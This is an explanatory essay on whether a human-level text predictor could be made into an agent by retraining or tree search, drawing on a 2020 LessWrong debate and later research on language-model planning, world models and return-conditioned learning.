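# Whether a human-level text predictor could become an agent by retraining or by wrapping it in tree search

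## What was asked, and what do "text predictor", "human-level" and "agent" mean?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that might come next. Developers train it on a very large body of human writing, a stage called pretraining, and the result is a base model. A base model continues whatever text it is given, whether a recipe or a quarrel, and has no task of its own. An agent, by contrast, observes its situation, chooses an action, observes the result and chooses again, and so brings about some outcome, as a chess program does when it wins.

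Developers can turn a base model into an agent in two obvious ways. They can train it further, either on examples of people acting or by rewarding it when its actions succeed. Or they can leave the model unchanged and build a program around it, such as one that considers many courses of action, uses the model to judge where each leads, and takes the most promising. How well either method works depends on how much of the skill an agent needs is already present in a system that understands language.

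### The 2020 exchange

In the autumn of 2020, two people on LessWrong, a discussion site with a long interest in AI, argued about whether a human-level text predictor could become an agent by retraining or by wrapping it in tree search. They were commenting on *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), a post by the pseudonymous essayist gwern that linked to an OpenAI paper on scaling laws. These laws describe how a model's prediction error falls smoothly as the model gets larger and uses more computation. OpenAI's researchers had found much the same curves for images, video and mathematics problems as for text. If the text curve continued, it would presumably reach human performance at some point, and the commenters wanted to know what kind of system that would produce.

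One of the two commenters was almost certainly Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on AI forecasting. That commenter promised a post on persuasion tools "someday soon", and Kokotajlo's *Persuasion Tools* (2020) appeared on 20 November. The other commenter doubted that human-level text prediction had much to do with being human-level in general. This commenter thought a future GPT that predicted text almost as well as a person might be very strange to talk to. It might be articulate and have a good short-term memory, but otherwise be like an amnesiac or a confabulator.

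Kokotajlo granted that the predictor by itself would not be an agent, but said one could retrain it as an agent "fairly easily" or put it inside a larger system that used tree search. The sceptic expected that a simple tree search around "GPT-6" (then a hypothetical, much larger successor to OpenAI's GPT-3) would give humanlike comprehension and "incredibly dumb agentive behaviour". Kokotajlo expected the combined system to be "probably pretty agentic", and asked whether AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, wasn't just tree search plus a predictor of who would win.

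The sceptic answered that Go is an unusually easy case because its rules fix a short list of legal moves. In the real world, the possible actions are partly continuous, the agent isn't given a list of them, and they change as things happen. To plan decades ahead, as people can, a search built on text generation would have to run through millions of small steps or approximate them. The agent would also have to manage its own thinking by deciding what is worth working out. The sceptic thought GPT-style models were making some progress on cumulative learning, where new knowledge builds on old, but none on managing thought or discovering new sets of actions.

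Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave a similar list in a getAbstract Journal interview, *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*. He named four kinds of system still missing on the way to human-level AI, including systems that really understand language, systems that direct their own thinking towards what they need to do, and systems that accumulate concepts instead of starting from scratch. Kokotajlo was in effect betting that these problems overlap, whereas a list like this makes them look separate, as if solving language would leave the others unsolved.

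The sceptic also explained why people might find Kokotajlo's view too easy to believe. In humans, understanding language and acting on goals have always come together, so people who try to imagine a human-level language model tend to imagine a person in a box. This is a fair warning about intuition. It removes one reason to expect comprehension and agency to arrive together, but gives no reason to expect one without the other.

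Kokotajlo agreed that human-level prediction might come long before human-level ability at everything. The sceptic accepted that search, a GPT and some reinforcement learning could produce agentic behaviour in a domain with few possible actions, that persuasion might be such a domain, and that a text predictor "could surprise us with humanlike planning". The sceptic also thought that even a system with little or no agency could matter as much as nuclear power, though not as much as the Industrial Revolution. They still disagreed about how large the gap was between a text predictor and an agent. The sceptic thought that building a goal-directed wrapper for the open world was at least as hard as building the language model inside it. Nearly all of this argument was about search, and Kokotajlo's other suggestion, retraining, got very little reply.

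### What a text predictor does

Language models work on tokens, which are common words and fragments of words. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 of them. At each position in a text the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the probability of a whole passage is the product of these:

p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

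In sampling, a program generates text by drawing one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adding it to the end of the text, and running the model again on the result.

Pretraining scores the model on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The score, called log loss, is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, measured in nats. If the model gave the actual token a probability of 20%, the loss is −ln 0.20 = 1.61 nats. At 90% the loss is 0.11 nats, and at 1% it is 4.61. The training procedure then adjusts the network's parameters slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss, and repeats this over an enormous number of tokens. Researchers often restate the average loss as perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss in nats. An average loss of 1.61 nats is a perplexity of 5, the same uncertainty as a fair choice among five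 tokens.

Suppose that in the training text the words "the forecast is for" are followed by "rain" 70% of the time and "snow" 30% of the time. A model that gives them probabilities of 70% and 30% has an average loss of 0.61 nats. A model that gives them 99% and 1% has an average loss of 1.39 nats, because its loss is 4.61 each time the word is "snow". Loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the text, which is why *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, by the machine-learning researcher Beren (2026), describes next-token prediction as literally matching the distribution of the data. No model can average below 0.61 nats in this example, because the same words are sometimes followed by "rain" and sometimes by "snow".

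The score does not depend on the effects of the model's output. During pretraining, the next token is the one the human author wrote, whatever probabilities the model assigned, so the model's predictions never affect the text it is given next. The model's output becomes part of its next input only during sampling.

### What an agent has to have

Russell defines an agent as "an entity that perceives and acts", which can cover people, robots, software and corporations. This is a little too broad for the 2020 dispute, because a base model that reads a prompt and emits a token could almost qualify. In the stricter sense needed here, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes, chooses actions, and thereby brings about outcomes it is set or disposed to reach.

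Suppose a program has to buy a train ticket on a website. Its *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. On the search results page, it might give 80% to clicking the cheapest train and 15% to changing the date. A *world model* predicts the next situation from the current one and an action, for instance that clicking "buy" will bring up a payment form. A *value function* estimates how likely a situation or an action is to end in success, so a page reading "sold out" gets a low value. *Tree search* can combine all three. The program uses the policy to pick some possible actions and the world model to predict where each would lead, then repeats this from the predicted situations. After a few rounds, it uses the value function to score the ends of the branches and takes the first step of the best branch. An agent can also act directly on its policy, without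 search, if the policy is good enough.

A base model and a policy are formally the same kind of object, since each takes the history so far and returns probabilities for what comes next. A base model's probabilities match what human authors tended to write, while a good agent's favour what works. The similarity is a large part of why Kokotajlo's "fairly easily" was worth taking seriously.

*Building AGI Using Language Models* proposes getting each of these parts from a single predictor by phrasing it as text to continue. For a policy, the prompt describes the situation and ends with "Here is a list of things I could do:", and the model continues from there. For a value function, the essay's example is an agent that wants paperclips. The prompt describes the agent going to eBay, sorting the paperclips by price and spending $100 on the first item, and ends with the question of how many paperclips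 it will have. A tree search can then use the answers to compare sequences of actions. This is a more detailed version of Kokotajlo's search proposal, but it does not answer the sceptic's objection, because the search can only be as good as the lists and the paperclip counts that the model supplies.

A model's *scaffold* is the program around it. The scaffold feeds the model observations, runs the actions the model writes, and keeps the record. It may carry out a tree search or just pass text back and forth in a loop.

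Retraining comes in two main forms. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a base model on chosen examples, such as transcripts of people buying train tickets. It usually keeps the same log loss, so the result is still a text predictor, but for a much narrower kind of text. In *reinforcement learning*, the model acts, something scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from an automatic check, such as whether a ticket arrived, or from a *reward model*, a second model trained on human ratings to do the scoring. This is the first point at which training depends on the outcomes of the model's actions. "Retrained as an agent" could mean either procedure, and the 2020 comments don't make clear which.

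### How good are people at predicting text?

Kokotajlo had earlier asked *Where is human level on text prediction*, worried that reaching human-level loss on internet text might require human-level general intelligence. The reasoning has some force because writing draws on logic, cause and effect, and knowledge of the world, and a model must pick these up to gain the last bit of predictive accuracy. Kokotajlo said the hypothesis would be pretty much false if GPT-3 already predicted text better than people while obviously lacking their general abilities.

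But nobody knew the human score. Figures then circulating, from a presentation by Steve Omohundro, put GPT-2 at a perplexity of 35.8, GPT-3 at 20.5 and humans at 12. Respondents on LessWrong soon noticed that the human number and the GPT numbers came from different collections of text. The human number came from a 2017 study in which people didn't predict any words, but rated sentences from "clearly inhuman" to "clearly human". The researchers fitted a curve relating those ratings to the perplexity of the language models they had, the best of which was small even for the time, and extrapolated it far beyond those models to the point where human sentences would lie.

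Estimates of when a text predictor would reach human level still depended heavily on what "human-level" meant. One respondent assumed it would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's computing power, and so estimated 2027 if spending on the largest projects kept growing at the same pace, or 2038 if one waited for the cost to fall to a billion dollars. Another guessed that GPT-3 was already much better than people at predicting text.

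In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues tested how well people predict text. In their first experiment, 60 participants read random passages of web text and guessed the single most likely next token at each position, seeing the right answer after each guess. Some were staff and advisers of the AI safety lab Redwood Research, and the rest were recruited from a Facebook group. They averaged 29% correct over 18,530 guesses, while GPT-3 got 56% on the same text. GPT-Neo-125M, which has less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, did better than every participant. Practice helped very little. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, about five hours' work, and still scored between 26% and 32%.

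Accuracy on the top guess ignores the rest of the probability distribution, and the models train on the whole of it. A person can't write down 50,000 probabilities, so the second experiment estimated human perplexity in a roundabout way. Each of 54 participants saw a passage and two candidate tokens, one the real continuation and the other drawn from GPT-2-small, a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. The participant said how likely each was, choosing from eleven settings between 1% and 99%. Such an answer gives the ratio r(x, y) of the person's probability for token x to that for token y. Since the probabilities of all tokens add up to one, the probability of the real token y is

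h(y) = 1 / Σₓ r(x, y)

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. Asking about every token would take 50,000 questions for each position. The researchers therefore asked about a few likely tokens, the ones GPT-2-small had proposed, and weighted the answers to make up for the choice. By this measure people came out worse than GPT-2-small.

The second result is less reliable than the first. It rests on 120 positions and 1,640 comparisons, some players found the scoring rule confusing, and the method gives worse scores to people who are bad at stating calibrated probabilities, as most people are. The top-guess experiment is simpler and its result is harder to explain away, but tokens are an unnatural unit for human readers. When Shlegeris and colleagues kept only the tokens that were whole words, about 62% of them, the gap shrank considerably. Also, nobody has trained for years at guessing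 tokens, as the best Go players do at Go. Someone who did might well beat the smallest models, but it is hard to believe they would close the gap between 29% and 56%.

Kokotajlo's own test went against the hypothesis, because GPT-2 wrote noticeably less coherent prose than a person does, even though models of about its size predict tokens better than people do. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one sensible continuation, while a predictor has to assign the right probability to every continuation that might occur. For that, it helps to know details that people ignore because nothing they care about depends on them, such as how common thousands of surnames are, or whether a particular author writes "that's" or "that is".

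Average loss can hide a lack of understanding. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on following the story, like the name of the murderer at the end of a detective novel, and that following it raises the probability of the right token from 10% to 90%. That lowers the loss on that token by 2.2 nats, but the average loss over the whole text by only 0.0022 nats per token. A model that never follows the story can make up the difference by being about two thousandths of a nat better on each of the other tokens. The experiments therefore do not refute the broader idea that pretraining pushes models towards reasoning, because there may be a great deal to learn in the last few hundredths of a nat. But passing the human average does not show whether a model has learned it.

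### Three things "human-level" can mean

On one reading, then, a human-level predictor is a model whose *loss* is as low as a person's. Small models had that by about 2020, if not before, and it was never a good place to put a milestone. *A proposed method for forecasting TAI* (the letters stand for transformative AI) withdraws an earlier forecast by the same author that had drawn a trendline through perplexity scores and noted where it crossed an estimate of the human score. The later proposal starts from a scaling law of the form

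L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

where N is the number of parameters in the model, D is the number of tokens it trains on, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to experiments. As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink towards nothing and the loss approaches E, roughly the entropy of the text itself, like the 0.61 nats in the weather example. A person's loss has no special place anywhere in this formula. The distance from E does.

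A much more demanding reading, based on that distance, counts a model as human-level when its text is indistinguishable from a person's over long stretches. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, use this reading to bound the computing power that human-level performance would take. They ask how much training a model needs before a trained expert can't tell its behaviour on a task from a human's over a long time horizon. Liu, in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, treats the judge as a statistician weighing two hypotheses, "human" and "machine", as the words come in. An ideal judge reading a person's text gains L − E nats of evidence per token on average, and needs 4.6 nats to reach odds of a hundred to one. Halving the avoidable part of the model's loss doubles the text the judge needs, from about 46 tokens at 0.1 nats above the floor to about 92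 at 0.05. A human judge is far from ideal and would need more in either case.

The sceptic of 2020 instead meant *humanlike comprehension* of language, which no single number measures. A model has it if it can read a passage and answer questions about it, follow the argument, or say what a character wants, about as well as a competent human reader.

The choice among the three definitions of "human-level" nearly decides the argument. If human-level loss is enough, GPT-Neo-1.3B was a human-level text predictor, and the sceptic would be right, because nobody would have trusted it to make even simple plans. Suppose instead that the model must write a year of emails, computer code and working notes that pass for a person's. The sceptic's articulate amnesiac could not pass that test, because the text would have to contain a year's worth of planning. Connecting a model that did pass to a keyboard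 would give something very close to an agent, so Kokotajlo would be right.

From here on, "human-level" means humanlike comprehension of passages as long as a person would read in one sitting. The threshold is blurry, and reasonable people could disagree about whether a given model has crossed it. The two commenters disagreed about whether a model that meets this standard would be very bad or surprisingly good at getting things done.

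## Which parts of agency does text prediction already teach?

The people who wrote a model's training text were usually trying to achieve something, such as selling a sofa, winning an argument or getting a program to run. A model that can tell what a writer wants has a better chance of predicting the next sentence. So pretraining may teach some of what an agent needs, even though it never rewards the model for bringing about an outcome and a base model isn't an agent.

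### Modelling the writer

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) starts from a simple account of writing, in which a person has beliefs about how the world is and desires about how it should be, forms an intention to communicate something, and writes words to carry it out. The training text contains only the words, so the model has to infer the beliefs and desires, as far as this helps it predict. For example, hardly anyone believes that rutabagas are sentient, so to plausibly continue a text that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that", the model has to infer something about what else such a person would believe.

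Andreas tested this on an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of propositions, A, a third believe another set, B, and the rest believe everything in both, even though the two sets contradict each other. Each article lists ten propositions its author believes, without identifying the author. Andreas trained a small neural network to predict 10,000 of these articles. The encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself, but most of the articles the network generated did not. Of the generated articles, 31% fitted an A author, 33% a B author, and 36% only an author who believes everything.

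Inferring the author's type lowers the loss. If A and B are equally large and have nothing in common, a network that recognises an A author can rule out half of all the propositions, which saves ln 2 = 0.69 nats on each proposition it predicts. The network did learn to recognise authors. A linear classifier could identify the author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. If each token is one proposition, no method could do much better, because an author who believes everything will by chance list five propositions from the same set one time in sixteen, and so look like an A or B author. The network also used this information when it wrote. When Andreas replaced its starting state with the average state from A articles, it wrote A-type text 89% of the time.

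Andreas found similar results in the literature on models of real text. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found a single neuron that tracked whether the reviewer liked the product, with 92% accuracy. When they fixed the neuron at its highest or lowest value, the network wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews. In 2021, Belinda Li, Nye and Andreas found that models reading laboratory instructions kept track of which beakers were full. After they edited the representation of a beaker to mark it as empty, the models never wrote an instruction to pour it out. The representation of the beakers is a small piece of a world model, and the choice of action depended on it. Li, Puig and colleagues likewise concluded in *Pre-Trained Language Models for Interactive Decision-Making* (2022) that language modelling produces representations useful for goals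 and plans, even outside language processing.

Andreas acknowledges that these are only a small part of what a person believes and wants. Andreas also writes that the language models of 2022 lacked abilities they would need to act on their own, namely forming new long-term memories, solving planning problems, and dealing with continuous perception and control. This list is close to the 2020 sceptic's. Planning is difficult for these models, Andreas explains, because standard planning algorithms branch and may run for as long as the problem requires, while a network does a fixed amount of computation for each token. A model can get around this by writing intermediate steps into its own text, but those steps take up room in the limited amount of text it can read at once.

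### The model and its characters

The same base model can write as a careful physicist or as a conspiracy theorist, so it is unclear whose beliefs and aims to attribute to it. *Simulators* (2022), an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who called GPT-3 "a chameleon that can take the shape of many different agents". The essay proposes distinguishing the model from the characters in its text. It compares the model to the laws of physics and the characters to things that move according to them. A person trying to catch a bus is governed by the laws of physics, but the laws themselves have no such goal. Similarly, a model can generate a character who plans and persuades without having the character's goal.

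The essay concludes from this that once a model has learned to predict, it can simulate agents with any goal and any level of skill, up to the limit of the model's own abilities. It calls this the prediction orthogonality thesis. A better predictor doesn't have to produce better agents. For example, if the text so far reads like the work of a poor chess player, a good predictor should predict another poor move.

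*Simulators* also explains why pretraining should not leave the model with a goal of its own, such as making text easier to predict. A system with that goal would steer conversations towards dull, repetitive text. But the model never acts on its predictions during pretraining, so training cannot reward output that makes later text more predictable. Many of the tokens it learns from also aren't actions that anyone chose. The model can learn something about the world from the year in a timestamp, for example, but nothing about pursuing a goal.

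A prompt may be enough to make a text predictor produce a character who behaves like an agent. But the character lasts only as long as it is the most likely continuation, and the story can change at any point. The most likely continuation may also be one in which the character fails, since in fiction an arrogant villain's brilliant plan usually goes wrong. The model supplies a policy for a great many possible agents, but nothing keeps it acting as any one of them, so it lacks the "set or disposed to reach" part of the definition of an agent.

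### Can predicting a writer be harder than being one?

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) argues that training on human text does not limit a model to the abilities of the people who wrote it. Suppose a web page lists products of two large prime numbers, each followed by its two factors. Whoever made the page only had to pick primes and multiply them, but a model predicting the page from left to right would have to factor each product, which is much harder. Less extreme cases are common. For example, the best prediction of a scientific paper's results section requires knowing in advance how the experiment came out. A writer may also spend days on a passage that the model has to predict in one pass through its network per token. The model even has to predict which mistakes a writer will make. Yudkowsky concludes that predicting human text is harder than being a human, and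 that a system which solved this task would probably not think like one.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agreed that there was no ceiling but doubted that the difficulty of perfect prediction tells us much about a model that is far from perfect. In a game of rock paper scissors where you see your opponent's move in advance but encrypted, perfect play would require breaking the encryption, but you could win a third of the games by guessing. Jan Kulveit, also an alignment researcher, argued that a predictor with limited resources would gain almost nothing from the enormous effort of predicting a writer's random slips, and that the easiest way to predict systematic mistakes is often to follow the same reasoning that led the writer to make them. Lists of numbers with their prime factors must also be a tiny part of the web, so a model that never learned to factor would have almost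 the same average loss.

I think the replies are right about real models, and Yudkowsky's argument is right about the limit. The argument rules out a ceiling at human level, but it doesn't establish which superhuman skills a model will learn on the way to that limit.

Christiano also asked whether a model's most useful thinking is the work it does to predict what people will write, or the human reasoning it reproduces when it predicts them. The loss function doesn't settle this. One could ask a model how a news story will turn out, or ask it to predict what a person would write while reasoning through the same question step by step. If the second method gives better answers, much of the model's ability consists of reasoning steps copied from people, which work for the model for the same reasons they work for people. An agent built on such a model would do best if it could think in writing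 before it acted.

Any extra ability the model gains may also not show in its output. A commenter called titotal imagined a model trained only on chess games between humans. To predict Magnus Carlsen's moves, the model would need a superb understanding of chess, but it would still output Carlsen's move, and the chess program Stockfish would easily beat it. So where Yudkowsky's argument holds, prediction can teach a model a skill without making it tend to use that skill to win.

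### Looking ahead in chess and in verse

A network can predict a good planner's next move by recognising patterns that tend to go with good moves, or by working out what would happen afterwards. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for the second method in Leela Chess Zero, an engine that combines a neural network with tree search, as AlphaZero does. They switched off the search and studied only the policy network, which has 109 million parameters, about as many as the smallest GPT-2.

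"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses about 22,500 puzzles that the Leela Chess Zero network solved and a weaker version did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network finds the knight move by looking ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of that move.

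To test this, the researchers made a small change to each position, such as adding or removing a piece, that greatly altered the network's output but hardly affected the weaker network's. They ran the network on both versions, then copied the activations for a single square (the numbers the network computes on the way to its answer) from the altered run into the original run. Copying the activations for the square where the third move lands, h4 in the example, lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average at layer 10, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. The most influential other square in each puzzle (excluding the altered square and the square of the first move, which obviously matter) lowered them by only 0.55 on average.

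Jenner and colleagues also found a component that carries information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. Setting one number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million of its kind, lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, though how far it looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

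How much this implies for language models depends on what the chess network was trained to predict. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports that its training target was how often a tree search had visited each move. The search had already looked ahead, so the network could lower its loss by learning to look ahead as well. Human text also contains the results of planning, but they are much more diluted. The chess experiments therefore show that prediction can produce planning when the prediction target is a planner's choice, but they don't show whether web text has the same effect.

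Sandmann and colleagues also found 8,648 puzzles in which the network reached the right move in its middle layers but then answered with a different one. The look-ahead was working normally in these positions, but the last layers overrode it in favour of safer play. When the researchers pushed the network's activations away from safe play, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. The network also has a second output that estimates the chance of winning, and in 97% of the puzzles that estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the network chose. A program that compared the two resulting positions would therefore nearly always have picked the better move. This supports Kokotajlo's wrapper, at least in chess, because a little search can recover knowledge that the policy fails to use.

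Anthropic's interpretability team reported planning in a language model in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line of verse ending in "grab it" and studied how it wrote a second line to rhyme. Before the model started the second line, its activations already represented "rabbit", the word that would end it. When the researchers suppressed this representation, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted a representation of "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green". The model had evidently chosen the last word first and then written a line to fit it. But Claude 3.5 Haiku is a post-trained model, so the experiment doesn't show whether pretraining alone taught it to do this. It would not be surprising if it did, since thinking of the rhyme early helps in predicting rhymed verse.

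### A simple plan that next-token training fails to teach

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, found a task that needs only a little planning but that ordinary next-token training fails to teach. The task uses a star-shaped map, in which several separate paths lead out from a central point and each point has a number. The prompt lists all the links between points in random order, then gives the start, which is always the centre, and the goal, which is the end of one path. The model must write out the path from start to goal.

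Suppose the paths are 7→3→9→4 and 7→12→5→8, and the goal is 8. The right answer is 7, 12, 5, 8. Starting from 7, choosing between 3 and 12 requires looking ahead. But it is easy to trace the links backwards from the goal: 8 comes after 5, 5 comes after 12, and 12 comes after 7.

Training discourages this method. As in pretraining, the model predicts each number given all the correct earlier ones. To predict the 5, it only has to find the link that starts with the previous number, 12. This shortcut doesn't use the goal, and it works for every number after the first step. The model learns the shortcut quickly and then learns nothing more from those numbers.

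The shortcut fails only on the first step, because several links start at the centre. To predict that step correctly, the model must trace the whole path backwards internally, with one lookup for each link. If any lookup is wrong, the answer is no better than a guess, so learning half of the method doesn't reduce the loss. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the model must therefore search blindly among combinations of lookups, whose number grows exponentially with the length of the path.

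They trained models on 200,000 maps until the models got every training example right, then tested them on new maps of exactly the same shape. With *d* paths to choose from, the models found the right one about 1/*d* of the time, no better than guessing. This happened with small transformers (the type of network behind GPT models), with a pretrained GPT-2 and with Mamba, a different type of network. To check that the shortcut caused the failures, the researchers started the models on a randomly chosen path and let them continue. In nearly every setting, the models followed that path to its end almost perfectly, whether or not it led to the goal.

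Two changes to the training helped. The first replaced the correct earlier numbers with a meaningless symbol, so that the model had to work out the whole path from the map. This usually made the task too hard to learn, but on some of the easier maps the models learned to solve it, including the first step. The second had the model write the path backwards from the goal, and even models trained from scratch then succeeded. The same network could therefore represent and learn the solution, and had failed before because of the order in which it had to give its answer.

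This differs from a more familiar objection to next-token prediction, that small errors add up. A model that goes wrong on 1% of tokens has an 87% chance of at least one error in 200 tokens. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that a program around the model might catch such errors and go back. It seems that such a program could also help with the star maps, although they think none could, because the model never learned the right first step. The models could follow any path to its end, so a program that tried each path in turn and checked where it led would solve every map. It would need a list of the possible first steps and a way to recognise the goal. The map provides both, but the real world provides no such list, as the 2020 sceptic complained.

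The chess network did learn to look ahead, which may have been because its training differed in two ways. It was not given the later moves of the correct line, so it had no comparable shortcut, and looking just one or two moves ahead helps in many chess positions, so it could improve gradually. Ordinary text falls between these two cases. A worked solution that sets out its reasoning before the answer gives the model a series of small steps to learn. Bachmann and Nagarajan note that their task lacks such a series, since the reversed path never appears before the first step. Prediction probably teaches least from writing that leaves out the planning behind it, such as a novel whose opening depends on an ending the author had already worked out.

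### What a general agent has to know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) examines whether agency requires the ability to predict. It proves that, under certain conditions, a system can't be good at reaching many different goals without having learned how its world works.

Their proof concerns a world with finitely many states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. An action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′* with a fixed probability P. The agent receives goals made up of as many as *n* steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or alternatives between such sequences. For every goal of this kind, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Anyone who can observe the agent's choices can then calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

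|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method is to have the agent choose between goals. In a simplified example, pulling a lever sometimes opens a door, and the agent can aim for the door to open at most three times in ten pulls or more than three times. A competent agent chooses the likelier goal. By changing the threshold and seeing where the agent's choice switches, we can work out how often the lever opens the door. The agent's policy must therefore contain that information, even if nobody set out to teach it.

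For an event with a probability of 50% and an agent that comes within 10% of the best possible success rate, the error is at most 24 percentage points when *n* is 11 and 7.5 points when *n* is 101. When goals are long, even an agent that usually fails must have accurate knowledge. With *n* at 1,001, an agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate must still have the probability right to within about 7 points. Rare events are an exception, because an agent can satisfy the bound and still be quite wrong about them in relative terms. An agent that only pursues the immediate result of its next action doesn't need a world model.

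The original theorem assumed that the agent sees the complete state of the world and never chooses at random. A language model that samples its actions and reads one web page at a time meets neither assumption. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the world and to agents that choose at random. It also shows that less general agents must contain a world model.

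It follows that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its world. This supports Kokotajlo's side to the extent that a base model has already learned this during pretraining. For example, a base model that can predict what happens after someone clicks "buy" has knowledge that every competent ticket-buying agent needs.

A system can contain a world model without being an agent. Someone who has just learned the rules of chess can say exactly which position any move will produce, but will still lose to almost everyone. Richens and colleagues note that an agent may have learned how its world works and still fail because it plans badly. A world model also contains no goal. Given a goal and unlimited computing time, a planner could derive a good policy from an accurate world model, and tree search approximates this in limited time. The chess beginner knows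 the rules such a search needs, but lacks the time to carry it out and a sense of which positions are worth reaching.

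## Does asking a predictor for successful behaviour make a good agent?

A base model can continue a record of almost any character's actions, and its training doesn't favour characters who succeed. The simplest way to turn it into an agent is to ask it to predict successful behaviour, which researchers call conditioning on success. Suppose a model has learned from many transcripts of people buying train tickets, each beginning with either "ticket bought" or "no ticket". We can then start a new transcript with "ticket bought", let the model predict the first action, carry it out on the real website, add the result to the transcript and repeat. This requires no search, and no training beyond ordinary prediction.

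### What the predictor returns

Let p(a) be the probability that people in the records take action *a* in the present situation, and p(success | a) the share of attempts that succeed after they take it. Bayes' rule then gives

p(a | success) = p(a) · p(success | a) / p(success)

The denominator is the same for every action, so the predictor weights each action by how often people take it times how often it works. The best agent would ignore how often people take an action and always choose the one with the highest success rate.

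A predictor asked for successful behaviour can do much worse than the best available choice. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give an example that amounts to a choice between two buttons. Suppose the good button works 99% of the time and the bad one 1% of the time, but people press the good one only once in a hundred tries. Half of all successes then come from the good button (0.01 × 0.99) and half from the bad one (0.99 × 0.01), so a predictor conditioned on success presses the good button half the time. It succeeds in 50% of its attempts, compared with about 2% for the people it learned from and 99% for always pressing the good button.

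### Decision Transformers

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained the best-known system of this kind, the Decision Transformer, on records of video games and simulated robots. It uses the same type of network as GPT. Each step of a record contains the total reward still to come in that attempt, the state of the game, and the action taken. The researchers could fill in the reward still to come because they knew how each attempt had ended. The network learns to predict the actions. To use it, the user enters the total reward they want, carries out the predicted action, subtracts the reward it earned from that total, and repeats.

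In a small demonstration, Chen and colleagues trained a network on random walks around a map, where each step subtracted a point from the walker's total until it reached the goal. When they asked for the highest possible total, the network produced shortest paths, though they had not trained it to search for them.

The Decision Transformer's results on harder tasks were good but uneven. Atari scores are on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is a professional gamer. On Breakout, the Decision Transformer scored 267.5, against 138.9 for the same network trained to imitate without reward information. On Qbert it scored only 15.4, while Conservative Q-Learning, a method that learns a value function, scored 104.2. On simulated walking robots, where 100 is an expert, the averages were 74.7 for the Decision Transformer, 63.9 for Conservative Q-Learning and 46.4 for plain imitation.

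Some of this gain probably comes from leaving out the bad attempts. Chen and colleagues also trained networks to imitate only the best 10%, 25% or 40% of the records. When records were plentiful, the best of these networks did about as well as the Decision Transformer.

### Luck, and successes nobody has had

These games and robots are nearly deterministic, so a series of actions that worked once will usually work again. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a game where it may not. An agent can take a certain reward of 1 or choose between two gambles. One of the gambles also gives 1 half the time, but it loses so much otherwise that its average is −2.5. If the records contain each choice equally often, a third of the attempts that earned exactly 1 were lucky gambles. A predictor asked for a reward of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17,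 however much data it has seen. Decision Transformers trained on this game did about as badly, with a best average of −0.02.

Asking a predictor for a higher reward can lower its average reward. In another example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, with numbers added, a safe option always gives a reward of 0.9, while a lottery gives 1 a tenth of the time and otherwise nothing. Only the lottery can give 1, so a predictor asked for 1 always chooses the lottery and averages 0.1.

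To fix this, Paster and colleagues group the records by what the agent did, ignoring the outcomes of chance events, and label each record with its group's average reward. A predictor asked for a high average then takes the certain reward every time. This works because the average reward that follows a way of acting is a value function, which conditioning was supposed to make unnecessary.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also prove a guarantee. Suppose a task has *H* steps, each worth at most one point, that chance disturbs any step with probability at most ε, and that a share α of the records achieve the total one asks for. The predictor then falls short of that total, on average, by at most

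ε (1/α + 2) H²

With ten steps, a disturbance rate of one in a thousand and a target total that 10% of the records achieve, the shortfall is at most 1.2 points out of a possible 10. If only 1% of the records achieve the target, the limit rises to 10.2 points, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the maximum total. The method is therefore well supported when asked for results that people often get, but poorly supported when asked for exceptional ones.

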